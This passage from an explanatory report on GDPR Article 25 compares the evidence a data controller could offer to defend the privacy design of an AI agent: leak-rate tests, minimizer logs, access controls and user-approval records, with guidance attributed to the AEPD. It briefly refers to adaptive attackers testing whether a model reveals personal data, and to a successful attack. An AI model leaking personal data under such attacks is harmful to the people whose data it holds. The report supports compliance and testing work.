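The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default* has the same list of factors and the same requirement for effective measures, so the arguments about training and mailboxes apply there too. The main difference is that UK courts make the final decision. They may consider the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the Bulgarian cyberattack, but it doesn't bind them because it came after the UK had left. A company with users in both places could therefore face the same duty but different rules on proof.

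### Evidence a controller could offer

A controller that has to defend its design will need records from before anything went wrong. The useful evidence depends on the approach:

| Approach | Evidence the controller could offer | What a regulator could question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained discretion | Leak rates on realistic tasks, including tests by attackers who adapt, repeated for each model version | Whether the tests cover the attack that succeeded |
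| Data minimizer | Logs of which fields reached the acting model, and error rates for each type of data | Whether the minimizer itself needed to read so much |
| Access limits and information-flow control | The policy, tests of the code that enforces it, and logs of blocked actions | Whether the labels and permissions were right |
| User approval | A record of what each request showed and what the user chose | Whether users understood the requests or approved them by habit |

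The evidence for trained discretion is statistical, so strong claims require many tests. Showing a leak rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attacks without a leak, by the 3/<i>n</i> estimate given earlier. The tests would also need repeating after an update, because a new version of the model may behave differently. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

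A system limit can be easier to prove than trained behavior. If the log shows that a diagnosis never entered the model's context, the controller doesn't have to estimate how often the model would have revealed it. But the log doesn't prove that the data that did enter the context was necessary. A log that contains the data also creates another copy to protect.

The AEPD suggests several kinds of evidence that would help with either approach. A controller can keep a fixed set of test cases with known correct results and rerun them whenever a component changes. It can also record the inputs and settings behind a decision so that someone can reproduce it, and trace where each piece of data came from and where it went. The AEPD warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

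Article 25(3) also lets a controller use an approved certification as one element of its proof of compliance, but the controller still needs other evidence.

User approvals are the easiest evidence to collect because the software can record every click, but they may not prove much. The AEPD cautions controllers against blaming the person who supervises an agent for faults in its design. If a traveler approved all forty of an agent's requests, the controller could use the log to prove the clicks, but would still have to explain why the agent needed to ask for so much.
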